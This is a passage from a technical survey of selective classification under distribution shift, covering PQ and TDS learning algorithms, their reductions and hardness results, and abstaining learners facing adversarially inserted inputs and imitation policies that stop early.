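Step 1 replaces the search over rivals with convex optimization. The unknowns are the coefficients of p, and the average to be maximized is linear in them. The limit on h·|p| becomes a set of linear constraints, as in L1 regression, and the limit on p² adds one convex quadratic constraint. Each round therefore solves two convex programs, one for h and one for 1 − h.

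A suitable threshold always exists in step 3. The average of a quantity that is never negative equals the area under the curve that shows, for each τ, the share of points above τ. Suppose no threshold between 0 and B worked. The curve for the accepted test points would then lie below R times the training curve plus Δ at every τ, and the average found in step 1 would be less than

R × 2ε/(2R + ε) + ΔB.

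Chandrasekaran and colleagues set Δ to ε²/(B(2R + ε)), which makes this sum exactly ε. But the filter reaches step 3 only if the average exceeds ε.

### How much of P the filter rejects

Suppose there are 1,000 training inputs and 1,000 test points, and R is 10. In one round the threshold might separate 300 test points and 20 training inputs from the rest. The filter accepts this removal because 30% is more than ten times 2%. In every later round, the share of test points removed must also be at least ten times the share of training inputs removed. The filter can remove each test point only once, so all rounds together reject at most 100 training inputs, or 10%.

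In general, the rejection rate under P is at most 1/R, plus a small allowance for sampling error and for the first step with the cap B. Each round removes at least a share Δ of the test set, so there are at most 1/Δ rounds. A selector built in few rounds is simple enough for its behaviour on a large sample to carry over to P and Q, and therefore to future inputs.

When the shift is small, a second bound is better:

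rejection rate under P ≤ (total variation distance between P and Q + ε)/(R − 1).

If R is 10 and the distance is 3%, the filter rejects at most about 0.3% of P, plus ε/9.

The second bound also yields a TDS learner that tolerates small shifts. The learner runs the filter on the test set and returns h if the filter rejects few enough points. With R = 2 and realizable labels, it with high probability accepts any test distribution within distance 5% of P, and the test error of h is at most 10% + ε whenever it accepts.

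### When the labels change too

So far f has labelled both distributions without errors. If no classifier in F does so, the filter still satisfies the bound by Chandrasekaran and colleagues given earlier,

accepted error mass under Q ≤ λ_test + (λ_train + λ_best)/r + ε.

Here r is the limit on the rejection rate under P, and λ_best is the lowest training error in F. The classifier f* has the lowest sum of training and test error rates, which are λ_train and λ_test. The transfer argument, with R set to about 1/r, explains each term. Under P, h and f* can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so they disagree at a rate of at most about λ_best + λ_train. The filter lets this disagreement grow by a factor of up to 1/r under Q. The classifier f* is itself wrong on a fraction λ_test of the test inputs.

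Suppose λ_train and λ_best are both 1% and λ_test is 0. Ignoring ε, a 10% limit on rejections then allows an accepted error mass of up to 20%. A 5% limit allows up to 40%, and a 20% limit allows up to 10%. The limits on rejections and accepted error are equal at √0.02, or about 14%. No PQ learner can avoid a loss of order √λ_train in the worst case, so a better algorithm could improve only the constant.

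The earlier result has much worse constants. Goel and colleagues bound the accepted error mass by a multiple of (λ_train + λ_test)/r, plus ε, and the outlier removal alone contributes a factor of 400/r. With a 10% limit on rejections, this factor is 4,000, so the proof gives a bound below 100% only if λ_train is less than 0.025%. To use either result, a designer has to assume values for λ_train and λ_test, because neither can be measured without test labels.

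### Running times

The filter's running time grows roughly as N^ℓ, so it depends mostly on the sandwiching degree ℓ. Chandrasekaran and colleagues compare their running times with the best earlier ones for PQ learning, holding the error and rejection limits constant.

| Class F | Training distribution P | Iterative Chow Filtering | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree-2 threshold functions | Uniform on {−1, 1}^N | Polynomial in N | 2^(O(N)) |
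| Constant-degree threshold functions | Gaussian | Polynomial in N | 2^(poly(N)) |
| Functions of a constant number of halfspaces | Isotropic log-concave | Polynomial in N | None |
| DNF formulas of size m | Uniform on {−1, 1}^N | N^(O(log² m)) | N^(√m), up to logarithms in the exponent |
| Circuits of size m and depth t | Uniform on {−1, 1}^N | N^((log m)^(O(t))) | N^(√m·(log m)^(O(t))), for formulas only |

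A threshold function gives label 1 where a particular polynomial is positive. A DNF formula gives label 1 if at least one of several conditions holds, each requiring certain features to have certain values. For DNF formulas, the best known L1 sandwiching degree grows with a power of log m, while the best known L2 degree grows with a power of m. The new running time is close to that of ordinary learning without a shift.

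These improvements are asymptotic. With base-2 logarithms and the unspecified constants ignored, log² m is smaller than √m only for formulas with more than 65,536 terms. The exponent in "polynomial in N" can also be very large, because the L1 gap has to be tiny. With ε = 5% and r = 10%, the proof requires a gap of at most εr/8, or 0.0625%. Even for the single cut-off at 0 with P uniform from −1 to 1, this takes a degree of about 5,000. For degree-2 threshold functions on {−1, 1}^N, the known degree bound grows as 1/(εr)⁹, which is 10¹⁸ when ε and r are both 10%. The degree for DNF formulas grows much more slowly, with log(1/(εr)).

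### What P must look like

Q can be any distribution, but P has to satisfy two conditions. The classifiers in F need sandwiching polynomials of low degree under P, and P must be hypercontractive. The second condition limits how far a polynomial's large values can exceed its average size. For a polynomial p of degree ℓ, for instance, it requires

E_P[p²] ≤ (2A)^(2ℓ) × (E_P[|p|])²,

where A is a constant that depends on P, and it sets similar limits on higher powers. Without it, a polynomial could be small on every training input in the sample and still be huge on a rare part of P, and the averages that the filter computes would be unreliable. All log-concave distributions are hypercontractive, and so are all distributions on {−1, 1}^N with independent coordinates.

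The condition on sandwiching polynomials is harder to meet. Most known bounds are for a Gaussian P or for inputs whose features are independent fair coin flips. Goel and colleagues name this restriction as the main limitation of their results, and it rules out direct application to lung scans or photographs. Rejectron's guarantee holds for every P but needs an ERM oracle, so a designer currently has to assume either the oracle or a simple training distribution. Chandrasekaran and colleagues remove the 2024 learner's limit on the size of the sandwiching polynomials' coefficients, which lets them cover halfspaces under log-concave distributions. They leave open whether efficient PQ learning needs sandwiching polynomials.

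## Which guarantees are computationally out of reach?

Rejectron can PQ learn any class from about d/ε² examples, up to logarithmic factors, whatever P and Q are. For conjunctions, which are rules like "label 1 if all of these features are present", the VC dimension d is at most the number of features. With 100 features and a million examples, Rejectron's limits on errors and rejections for a given test set would each be about 6.5%. But Rejectron must also find the rival that disagrees most with h. There are 2¹⁰⁰ conjunctions of 100 features, and checking them all at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years.

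A cleverer algorithm might avoid the exhaustive search. Theorists call an algorithm efficient if its running time is polynomial in N, 1/ε and 1/δ. Polynomial methods come close to this standard for some well-behaved P, but an efficient algorithm for arbitrary P is much less likely.

### Errors on one side only

PAC (probably approximately correct) learning and agnostic learning are good reference points. In PAC learning, some f in F fits all the labels, training and test inputs come from the same P, and the learner needs an error rate below ε. In agnostic learning, the labels can be arbitrary, and the learner's error rate must be within ε of the lowest in F. Agnostic learning is much harder than PAC learning for many classes.

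Kalai, Kanade and Mansour defined a task between the two in 2012, called reliable agnostic learning. The labels are again arbitrary. A positive reliable learner must give label 1 to almost no input whose label is 0. It must also miss at most ε more of the 1s than the best classifier in F that makes no such false positives. A negative reliable learner does the same with the labels swapped, and a class is reliably learnable if both tasks are efficient. (Rivest and Sloan used "reliable" differently, for a learner whose every answer is correct.)

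Suppose the inputs 1 to 8 have the labels 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1. No cut-off rule fits them. A positive reliable learner puts the cut-off between 5 and 6 and misses the 1 at input 4, while a negative reliable learner puts it between 3 and 4 and mislabels input 5.

In *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, Kalai and Kanade proved that a class is PQ learnable exactly when it is reliably learnable. Their algorithm, Slice-and-Dice, turns a reliable learner into a PQ learner. It fits a classifier h to the training data, then treats the inputs that h labels 0 separately from those that h labels 1.

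1. Build an artificial dataset. Half of it consists of inputs from P with their true labels, and the other half consists of accepted inputs from Q, all labelled 1.
2. Run the positive reliable learner on this dataset to get a classifier g.
3. If g gives label 1 to less than ε/2 of the accepted test inputs in the group, stop. Otherwise reject every input in the group that g labels 1, and repeat.

The true rule f has no false positives on the artificial dataset, because f assigned every 0 label in it. So g must give label 1 to nearly as many of the test inputs as f does. The errors of h in this group are exactly the inputs that f labels 1. If there are many, g finds a large set to reject and the loop continues.

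The loop rejects little of P. Each g makes almost no false positives, so it selects almost no inputs from P with label 0. Any inputs from P with label 1 that it selects are errors of h, which are rare. With ε = 5%, the loop runs for at most about 120 rounds, and the learner makes each g accurate enough that the total fraction of P rejected is at most ε plus the error rate of h.

A small example shows why the algorithm splits the inputs by h's label. Linear separators through the origin always give opposite labels to x and −x. Suppose P produces only u and −u, while Q also produces v and −v, in a new direction. The selector should reject both v and −v, but no separator gives label 1 to both. However, h labels only one of them 0, and among the inputs with that label, a separator can give label 1 to that one and label 0 to the training input.

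The converse reduction starts from data with arbitrary labels. It gives a PQ learner the inputs labelled 0 as the training set and the inputs labelled 1 as the unlabelled test set. Let g* be the classifier in F that makes no false positives and misses the fewest 1s. Since g* labels the whole training set 0, the PQ guarantee applies with g* as the true rule, even though the reduction never identifies g*. The reduction outputs 0 where the PQ learner accepts the input and labels it 0, and 1 everywhere else. This gives few false positives, because the PQ learner rejects few training inputs and can be made to mislabel few of them. The PQ learner also makes few errors relative to g* on the test inputs it accepts, so the resulting classifier misses hardly more 1s than g* does.

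### Parities and conjunctions

A parity rule gives label 1 if an odd number of the features in some unknown set are present, and label 0 otherwise. Parity rules are easy to PQ learn. Suppose each input is a string of 0s and 1s, and the training data are 110 with label 1 and 011 with label 0. Adding the two strings position by position, with 1 + 1 = 0, gives 101, and adding their labels the same way gives 1. Every parity rule that fits the training data therefore gives label 1 to 101. No sum of the training inputs gives 100, and the rules that fit are evenly split on its label.

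The selector accepts an input exactly when it is a sum of training inputs, which Gaussian elimination can check quickly. This is the unanimity rule, so it makes no errors under any Q. It also rejects little of P. Half of the version space V is wrong on any rejected input, so if the selector rejected more than ε of P, the classifiers in V would have an average error above ε/2, which enough training data rules out.

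One wrong training label can make the sums wrong, and nobody knows an efficient agnostic learner for parities. The security of several cryptographic systems depends on none existing. If none exists, PQ learning is strictly easier than agnostic learning, and the ERM oracle that Rejectron and min-max abstention use is more powerful than PQ learning requires.

PQ learning seems to be harder than ordinary learning, even for conjunctions. An ordinary learner can simply start with every feature in the rule and delete each one that is absent from some positive example. But a PQ learner for conjunctions could also be used to solve the long-standing problem of learning DNF formulas, which are ORs of conjunctions.

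Suppose a DNF formula with ten conjunctions labels the data, and half the labels are 1. None of the conjunctions makes a false positive, and at least one holds for a tenth or more of the positive inputs. A positive reliable learner for conjunctions must do almost as well as that one, so its output is right on about 55% of the data. (If the formula requires a feature to be absent, the learner adds a feature for its absence.) Boosting combines many classifiers that are slightly better than chance, each trained on reweighted data, into an accurate one. An efficient positive reliable learner for conjunctions would therefore give an efficient learner for DNF formulas under any distribution, which researchers have sought since Leslie Valiant posed the problem in 1984.

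This barrier does not contradict the DNF result of Chandrasekaran and colleagues, which holds only when P is uniform.

### Rejecting the whole test set

Perhaps a learner could avoid the difficulty by accepting or rejecting each test set as a whole, as in TDS learning. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, introduced this model and required two conditions to hold with probability at least 1 − δ:

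- if the learner accepts, its classifier has an error rate of at most ε under Q;
- if Q = P, the learner accepts.

Testing whether Q equals P can take too many samples to be practical. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto, 2026) cites a result that testing whether a distribution on N-bit strings is uniform takes on the order of 2^(N/2) samples, or about 10¹⁵ for N = 100. But the learner only needs to detect shifts that could affect the error, so it can look for the classifier in F whose disagreement with h grows most from P to Q. Rosenfeld and Garg use a critic to search for this maximum growth. The number of samples needed to estimate it is modest because it depends on the VC dimension, but the known algorithms take exponential time even for halfspaces.

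Any PQ learner gives a TDS learner, which rejects the whole test set if the PQ learner's selector rejects too much of it. A conversion from TDS to PQ looked much less likely. Suppose 1% of a test set is a new kind of spam and the rest comes from P. A TDS learner that must keep its error rate below 0.5% may reject the whole set, which doesn't show which examples are spam.

### From one rejection to a selector

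In 2026, Klivans and colleagues proved the converse. Their reduction runs the TDS learner on many test sets and uses its outputs to distinguish individual inputs.

If the TDS learner accepts Q, the PQ learner uses the TDS learner's classifier and rejects nothing. If the TDS learner instead rejects samples from Q at least 2% of the time, but samples from P at most 1% of the time, one can find a training set for which it accepts m test inputs from P with a probability at least 0.003 higher than m test inputs from Q. Replacing the inputs from P with inputs from Q one at a time then lowers the acceptance probability by at least 0.003 in total, so at least one replacement lowers it by at least 0.003/m.

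This gives a test for one input x. The test places x in that position, with inputs from Q before it and inputs from P after it, and runs the TDS learner. The learner is slightly more likely to accept if x came from P than if it came from Q. For m = 1,000, the two acceptance probabilities differ by about three in a million.

The algorithm strengthens the test by sending each input through a branching program, which is a grid of nodes. A weak test at each node moves the input one step down and either left or right. Inputs from P drift to the right and inputs from Q to the left. After T steps the drift is about T/m and random fluctuations are about √T, so the two groups separate once T is well above m². Different paths can meet at the same node, which keeps the number of nodes near T² instead of 2^T.

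Each node needs its own weak test, built from the inputs that reach it. The algorithm therefore runs the TDS learner again at each node, and the learner may now accept. Standard boosting methods such as AdaBoost would fail because they reweight the inputs, and a classifier that is accurate on a reweighted Q may be inaccurate on Q itself. In the branching program, if the learner accepts at a node, it outputs a classifier that is accurate on the part of Q that reaches the node, so the algorithm keeps that classifier and stops at that node.

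The program ends up dividing the inputs into three kinds of region:

- Where the TDS learner accepts, the selector accepts too, and h uses the classifier for that region.
- Where almost all inputs come from Q, the selector rejects. P gives each such region at most ε times the probability that Q does, so together these regions contain at most ε of P.
- Where almost all inputs come from P, the selector accepts and h can output any label. Together these regions contain at most ε of Q.

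If each classifier errs on at most ε of the test inputs in its region, the probability under Q that an input is accepted and misclassified is at most 2ε, and the rejection rate under P is at most ε. The full proof has larger constants because the algorithm must estimate these probabilities.

The reduction is efficient in theory but far too slow to use. In the version for labels that no classifier in F fits, it multiplies the TDS learner's running time by about m⁶, which is 10¹⁸ for m = 1,000.

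It also needs a TDS learner that works for every P, because the inputs from P that reach a given node can have almost any distribution. Whether the equivalence holds for a fixed P, such as a Gaussian, is open. Klivans and colleagues point out that constant-depth circuits under uniform P have an efficient TDS learner but no known efficient PQ learner. The filter that Chandrasekaran and colleagues published in the same month narrows this gap by PQ learning such circuits in slightly more than polynomial time.

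### Halfspaces with a margin

Because of the equivalence, TDS learning is probably also hard for simple classes when P is arbitrary. For halfspaces, Klivans and colleagues show that reaching accuracy ε is at least as hard as learning an intersection of about 1/ε halfspaces in the ordinary setting. No efficient algorithm is known even for an intersection of two.

The unanimity rule is consistent with this. It is fast for halfspaces and never mislabels a point it accepts, but for some P it rejects every new point.

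Conjunctions show that a margin does not remove the barrier here, though it often makes halfspaces easier to learn. For a boundary through the origin, a point's margin is its distance from the boundary divided by its distance from the origin. The rule "features 1, 2 and 3 are all present" is the halfspace x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≥ 2.5. The sum is always a whole number, so it differs from 2.5 by at least 0.5. If we add a constant coordinate of 1 to move the boundary through the origin, every input with 100 features has a margin of at least 1.6%. For any conjunction, the margin shrinks no faster than a power of N.

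The reduction from PQ to TDS learning preserves this margin because it divides the inputs into regions without moving them. A TDS learner that was efficient in N, 1/ε and 1/margin would therefore give an efficient PQ learner for conjunctions, and so an efficient learner for DNF formulas. The argument does not exclude a learner that is fast for large margins and slows down sharply as they shrink.

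### Asking for labels before the test

Klivans and colleagues avoid the barrier for halfspaces by allowing membership queries, which let the learner obtain the label of any input it chooses. The learner must make these queries before it receives the test set, since otherwise it could query the test labels.

The target is a linear separator through the origin with an unknown weight vector w of length 1. The learner queries the labels, +1 or −1, of many random Gaussian points, multiplies each point by its label and takes the average. With suitable scaling, this average ŵ is close to w. If it is within γ/3 of w, then ŵ·x differs from w·x by at most γ/3 for every x of length 1. The selector accepts x when |ŵ·x| is at least 2γ/3. The sign of ŵ·x is then correct on every accepted point, and the selector accepts every x whose margin |w·x| is at least γ.

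But almost all of P may lie close to the boundary, so the learner first applies a Forster transform, a linear map followed by rescaling that spreads the training points evenly over all directions. At least a fraction 1/(4N) of the points then have a margin of 1/(2√N) or more, whatever w is. (If too many points lie in a subspace, the learner works inside it.) The learner accepts the points with a large enough estimated margin, removes them and repeats this on the rest. After about 4N·ln(2/ε) rounds, at most a fraction ε/2 of the training points remain.

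With high probability, every accepted label is correct under every Q. The learner can build the selector without the test inputs. The running time is polynomial, but for N = 100 and ε = δ = 1%, the stated constants allow about 2,100 rounds and three trillion queries.

The learner must also be able to query any point in space, which is a strong requirement. Earlier work proved exponential lower bounds for this kind of error-free learning when the queries must stay within a ball of fixed radius. In many applications, nobody could answer queries about arbitrary points. For example, a radiologist cannot label a random array of pixels.

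Queries do not help with every such problem. In *Limitations of Membership Queries in Testable Learning*, Lange and Qiao (2025) study a model without distribution shift, where the labels are noisy and the learner may refuse to answer if the data violate its assumptions. They show that learning in this model remains hard with queries whenever agnostic learning from random examples is hard. The algorithm for halfspaces, by contrast, relies on labels that fit a separator exactly.

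### Theorems and conjectures

The equivalences between reliable, PQ and TDS learning are theorems, and they would hold even if all three tasks turned out to be easy. But the hardness results for conjunctions and halfspaces assume that no efficient algorithm learns DNF formulas or intersections of halfspaces. Decades of failed attempts give some evidence for this assumption. Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz added more in 2016 by showing that learning DNF formulas is hard if it is hard to prove that random logical formulas of a certain kind have no solution. A fast DNF learner would remove this barrier, but it would not by itself provide a PQ learner for conjunctions, because the reduction goes the other way.

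Some limits have been proven without relying on a conjecture, even for well-behaved P. Klivans and colleagues showed in 2023 that TDS learning takes time exponential in N for monotone functions under uniform P, and for convex sets under Gaussian P. (A function is monotone if adding a feature never changes the label from 1 to 0.) Ordinary learning of either class takes time exponential in only about √N. Since a PQ learner yields a TDS learner for the same P, PQ learning also takes exponential time.

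Other lower bounds apply only to some algorithms. A statistical query algorithm can request averages over P and Q, which it receives with a small error, but it cannot access individual examples. Gradient descent and many methods based on averages of polynomials fit this description. Stavropoulos (2026) proves in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* that such algorithms need time N^(Ω(1/ε)) to TDS learn halfspaces under Gaussian P when the labels are noisy. With noiseless labels, the 2023 learner needs only time N^(O(log(1/ε))).

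Stavropoulos's bound uses a stricter definition of success than usual. The usual definition allows a test error of up to λ plus the lowest training error in F plus ε, where λ is the lowest sum of training and test error for any classifier in F. Without any shift, this allows three times the lowest error in F, plus ε, and known lower bounds for agnostic learning do not apply to a target this loose. Stavropoulos requires that, for every g in F, the disagreement between h and g under Q exceed g's training error by at most ε. This limits the test error to λ + ε and makes TDS learning at least as hard as agnostic learning.

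A statistical query lower bound does not rule out every fast algorithm. Parities have an exponential statistical query lower bound, yet Gaussian elimination learns them quickly from noiseless labels because it works with individual examples.

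## What changes when adversarial inputs arrive one at a time?

The learners described so far receive clean training data first, then the test inputs in a batch. A spam filter, by contrast, must handle each message as it arrives and learn from a stream that includes whatever spammers send. Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023) formalized this problem in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*.

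The adversary first fixes a distribution P of clean inputs and a true rule f in F. In each of T rounds, it either inserts an input of its choice or lets one be drawn at random from P, and it must decide before it sees the draw. The learner must immediately label the input or abstain, and then sees the true label, even for an inserted input. It never finds out which inputs were inserted.

Two counts measure its performance:

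- mistakes, which are wrong labels on any input, clean or inserted;
- wrongful abstentions, which are abstentions on clean inputs.

The learner is not penalized for abstaining on an inserted input. If it were, no learner could do well even on cut-off rules, because the adversary could insert an input from the disputed region in every round, and a guess there may be wrong half the time. If each abstention carried Chow's penalty α, with α below 1/2, the learner would lose at least α per round on average, however long it had been learning.

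The learner cannot count its own wrongful abstentions, because nobody tells it which inputs were clean. The results below therefore predict a learner's performance but do not certify it for a particular stream.

### Cut-off rules, round by round

Let P be uniform from 0 to 10, and let the true rule give label 1 to inputs at or above 4.2. The learner follows the unanimity rule.

| Round | Input | Origin | Answer | True label | Still in dispute |
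|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | clean | abstains | 1 | below 7 |
| 2 | 2 | clean | abstains | 0 | between 2 and 7 |
| 3 | 4.5 | inserted | abstains (free) | 1 | between 2 and 4.5 |
| 4 | 8 | clean | 1 | 1 | between 2 and 4.5 |
| 5 | 3.2 | inserted | abstains (free) | 0 | between 3.2 and 4.5 |
| 6 | 3 | clean | 0 | 0 | between 3.2 and 4.5 |

The learner has made no mistakes and two wrongful abstentions. It would have had to abstain in round 6 if the adversary had not inserted 3.2 in round 5. Insertions come with correct labels, so for this class they can only shrink the disputed region.

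Heinzler (2025), in *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings*, explains why wrongful abstentions are rare. The i-th clean input can be in dispute only if it is the nearest to the cut-off on its side among the first i clean inputs. At most two inputs meet this condition, and every order of arrival is equally likely, so the chance is at most 2/i. Adding up these chances gives at most about 19 expected wrongful abstentions over 10,000 clean inputs, and about 2 ln T over T clean inputs. The adversary can choose when clean inputs arrive but not their values, so it cannot raise this bound.

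For intervals, the unanimity rule may abstain in every round, as it did earlier on a fixed training set with no positives. A learner that risks a mistake does much better. It gives each new input the label shared by its nearest neighbours on either side, treating the ends of the line as 0s, and abstains if they differ. It errs at most once, on the first input with label 1, because that input locates the interval. After that, it abstains only when an end of the interval lies between the two neighbours.

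### When the learner knows the clean distribution

Goel and colleagues extend the idea of learning from mistakes to any class of finite VC dimension d, if the learner knows P. Let ρₖ be the probability that the classifiers in V can label k fresh inputs from P in every possible way. For k = 1, this is the probability that classifiers in V disagree on a clean input. The learner starts with k = d and computes how each possible label for the new input would change ρₖ.

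Suppose F is the set of intervals, P is uniform from 0 to 1, and the first input is 0.1. Intervals can label any two distinct points in all four ways, so ρ₂ is 1. If 0.1 has label 1, the interval contains it, and two fresh points can then take all four labellings only if they fall on opposite sides of 0.1. That has probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 18%. If 0.1 has label 0, the two points must fall on the same side, which has probability 82%. The learner answers 0. If that is a mistake, ρ₂ falls to 18%.

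At level k, the learner abstains if ρₖ would keep at least 60% of its value under both labels, and otherwise predicts the label that leaves ρₖ larger. Every mistake therefore cuts ρₖ by more than 40%. Once ρₖ falls to T^(−k) or below, the learner moves down to level k − 1, and after level 1 it follows the unanimity rule. The learner thus makes at most about 2k·ln T mistakes at level k, for a total of order d² log T.

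Wrongful abstentions are rare because ρₖ₊₁ limits how often the learner abstains on clean inputs at level k. If k points can take every labelling whichever label x has, then x and those k points together can take every labelling. When the learner abstains on x, at least a fifth of ρₖ comes from such sets of k points. Averaged over clean inputs x, the probability of drawing such a set is at most ρₖ₊₁, so the learner abstains on a clean input with probability at most 5ρₖ₊₁/ρₖ. The thresholds keep this below 5/T, so the learner makes at most five wrongful abstentions per level in expectation. Goel and colleagues bound the expected total by 6d.

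For intervals over 10,000 rounds, the argument limits the learner to 56 mistakes and an average of 12 wrongful abstentions, even if the adversary inserts almost every input. The learner doesn't need to see the true label after it abstains.

Assuming that the learner knows P is demanding, however, because the learner compares probabilities as small as T^(−d). Edelman and Goel (2026) note in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* that estimating these probabilities naively would take T^(O(d)) clean samples. For intervals and 10,000 rounds, that is on the order of 100 million samples.

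### When the learner does not know it

Without P, the learner has only the stream, and the adversary may have written most of it. For classes of VC dimension 1 and for rectangles with sides parallel to the axes, Goel and colleagues found rules that still work. (Heinzler later corrected inaccuracies in their arguments.)

In one example, inputs are points in the plane, labeled 1 inside a rectangle and 0 outside it. The learner answers 0 until it receives an input with label 1, and then tracks R, the smallest rectangle containing all such inputs. When a disputed input x arrives outside R, the learner counts the earlier inputs that have a coordinate between R and x. It answers 0 if there are at least m of them and abstains otherwise.

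If the answer 0 is wrong, R must expand to include x, passing at least m of those coordinates. Each earlier input has two coordinates, and R can pass each only once, so the learner makes at most about 2T/m mistakes.

R always stays inside the true rectangle, whatever the adversary inserts, so the learner can wrongly abstain on a clean input outside the true rectangle only if fewer than m clean inputs separate it from that rectangle in each coordinate. At most 2m of the first i clean inputs are that close, and at most four more could cause an abstention because they define the edges of R. The chance of abstaining on the i-th clean input is therefore at most (2m + 4)/i. Summed over the stream, this bounds the expected number of wrongful abstentions by about (2m + 4)·ln T.

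A larger m means fewer mistakes and more abstentions. With m of order √(T/log T), both are of order √(T log T). For a million rounds, the theorem's bounds are about 5,300 mistakes and 10,600 wrongful abstentions. If the learner knew P, the bounds would be about 270 mistakes and 24 wrongful abstentions.

### What knowing P is worth

Edelman and Goel prove that this gap exists, even for a class of VC dimension 1. Their inputs are the nodes of a tree in which every node has at least √T children. Each classifier gives label 1 to the nodes on one path from the root to a leaf, and 0 to all others.

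Suppose the stream has T = 10,000 rounds. The adversary picks a path at random and divides the stream into 100 blocks of 100 rounds. In each block, the inputs are drawn at random from 100 children of one node on the path, exactly one of which is also on the path. One randomly chosen block is clean, and the adversary inserts the other 99. The stream looks the same whichever block is clean.

A learner that always abstains makes 100 wrongful abstentions, all in the clean block. A learner that answers 0 until it sees the special child errs once in every block where that child appears, which is about 63 blocks on average. Mixing the two strategies does not help, because in most rounds either choice adds order 1/√T to the expected number of mistakes and wrongful abstentions, so the total over T rounds is at least of order √T. But a learner that knew P could recognize the clean block, abstain without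 penalty in the other 99, and make at most one mistake.

This lower bound matches the 2023 upper bound for VC dimension 1 up to logarithmic factors. Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, extend it to learners that treat mistakes and wrongful abstentions unequally. For one class of VC dimension 1 and any β from 0 to 1, an adversary can force either T^β/32 expected mistakes or T^(1−β)/2 expected wrongful abstentions over T rounds. The 2023 method, suitably tuned, guarantees at most 2T^β mistakes and T^(1−β)·log T wrongful abstentions. With a million rounds and β = 1/3, those limits are 200 mistakes and about 138,000 wrongful abstentions.

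For richer classes, the table shows how the sum of the two counts grows when P is unknown, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Class | Growth | At T = 1,000,000 | Adversary | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VC dimension 1 | T^(1/2) | 1,000 | adaptive | Goel and colleagues |
| Halfspaces in the plane | T^(2/3) | 10,000 | adaptive | Edelman and Goel |
| Halfspaces in any fixed dimension | T^(3/4) | 31,600 | adaptive | Yu and Blanchard |
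| Any class of finite VC dimension | T^(3/4) | 31,600 | oblivious | Yu and Blanchard |

An oblivious adversary fixes its insertions in advance, while an adaptive one reacts to the clean inputs and the learner's answers.

In the plane, the learner uses pairs of earlier inputs. A separator either orders the two inputs in a pair along its weight vector or ties them, which gives three possible outcomes. The learner counts how many of these outcomes are still consistent with the other labelled inputs, then sums the counts over all pairs. It labels a new input only if an error would lower this sum by at least a threshold m. Over a stream of T inputs, the sum can grow by only about 3T²/2, so the learner makes at most about 3T²/(2m) mistakes. Wrongful abstentions grow as √m, so choosing m of order T^(4/3) makes both quantities of order T^(2/3).

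Yu and Blanchard observe that a modest number of clean inputs would be enough to estimate the probabilities ρₖ if the learner could tell which inputs were clean. Since it can't, their algorithm, AbstainBoost, runs a separate learner for every subset of rounds up to a certain size and every possible labelling of that subset, then combines their answers by a kind of majority vote. One of these learners uses only clean inputs with their true labels, and the vote does nearly as well as that learner.

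This shows what is possible in principle, but the algorithm is impossible to run in practice because it uses an astronomical number of learners. For d = 2, the stated constants require more than 150 million clean inputs before even the best learner has a wrongful abstention rate below 18%. The square-root lower bound also leaves room for better rates than T^(3/4). It is still unknown whether every class of finite VC dimension has comparable guarantees against an adaptive adversary.

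### Wrong labels in the stream

All these methods discard a classifier as soon as it contradicts one label, so a single wrong label can exclude the true rule, just as it can in a fixed training set.

Heinzler studies random classification noise, where each label is flipped independently with a fixed probability. The adversary still chooses inputs but has no control over the flips. For cut-off rules, Heinzler gives a learner that abstains in the disputed region and proves bounds on both expected counts. The hard part is deciding when to shrink that region, since no single label is conclusive and the adversary influences where the labeled points lie. The thesis also identifies obstacles to extending the methods based on ρₖ to noisy labels but does not overcome them.

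### Stopping an imitator in time

A self-driving car's actions affect what it sees next, unlike a learner's answers in a stream, which do not determine which clean inputs come next. One wrong turn can therefore take the car somewhere its training never covered. *Learning When to Stop*, by Goel and colleagues, studies this case, returning to clean training data and a batch of unlabelled test data. The learner sees an expert's states and actions in a training environment. From a test environment with different dynamics, it sees only the states the expert passed through, as in dashcam footage without a record of the steering. The learner outputs a policy, which chooses an action in each state, and a rule for stopping partway.

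The stopping rate is the probability that the policy stops early in the training environment. The regret is the policy's expected cost in the test environment before it stops, minus the expert's cost under the same stopping rule.

Applying Rejectron separately at each of the H steps of a run would require a number of training runs that grows with H². The algorithm SeqRejectron avoids this by checking whole runs. It picks a base policy and a small set of other policies, called validators, from the version space, which here contains the policies that match every expert action in the training data. The base policy acts as long as every validator would choose the same action, and it stops at the first disagreement.

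The validators only have to object by the time the base policy first departs from the expert, because until then the two behave identically. The learner does not know which policy is the expert's, but a symmetry argument shows that a small set of validators is enough. If 19 validators and one challenger are drawn independently from the same distribution over the version space, at most one of the 20 can be strictly the first to disagree with the base policy on any test run. The challenger is therefore that one with probability at most 5%. By the minimax theorem, the learner can then choose a random set of 19 validators that achieves the same bound, on average over the test runs, against every policy in the version space, including the expert's.

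The size of the set does not depend on H or on the number of policies. Adding validators lowers the regret but causes more stops in the training environment, which is the same trade-off as in Rejectron. With n runs from each environment and a finite class Π of deterministic policies, the stopping rate and the regret, as a share of the maximum cost of a run, are both of order √(log|Π|/n), up to logarithmic factors. For a million policies and a million runs from each environment, 280 validators give a stopping rate of at most 0.8% and a regret of at most about 8% of the maximum cost, with 95% confidence. (This ignores the error from computing the validator distribution approximately.)

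The theorem does not limit how often the policy stops in the test environment. Limiting this requires bounding the total variation distance between the training and test environments, and also allowing for the policy's own actions leading it into unfamiliar states.

Experts who act at random need a different rule, because two policies may differ slightly at every step without ever clearly disagreeing. For these experts, SeqRejectron compares each validator's action probabilities with the base policy's and keeps a running total of the squared Hellinger distance, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. It stops when any validator's total passes a threshold. The proof requires on the order of 1/ε⁵ labelled runs to bring both the stopping rate and the relative regret down to ε, compared with 1/ε² for deterministic policies. Goel and colleagues show that learners restricted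 to base policies from Π need at least on the order of 1/ε³ runs, even when each run has only one step.

The experiment for this version used a simulated lunar lander trained without wind and then flown in a crosswind, with 30 runs from each environment and three validators. With a suitable threshold, the policy rarely handed control to the expert in still air but handed it over much more often in the wind. The theorem does not cover this experiment because the validators came from a sampling heuristic.

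## How is a neural network with an abstain output certified against small input changes?

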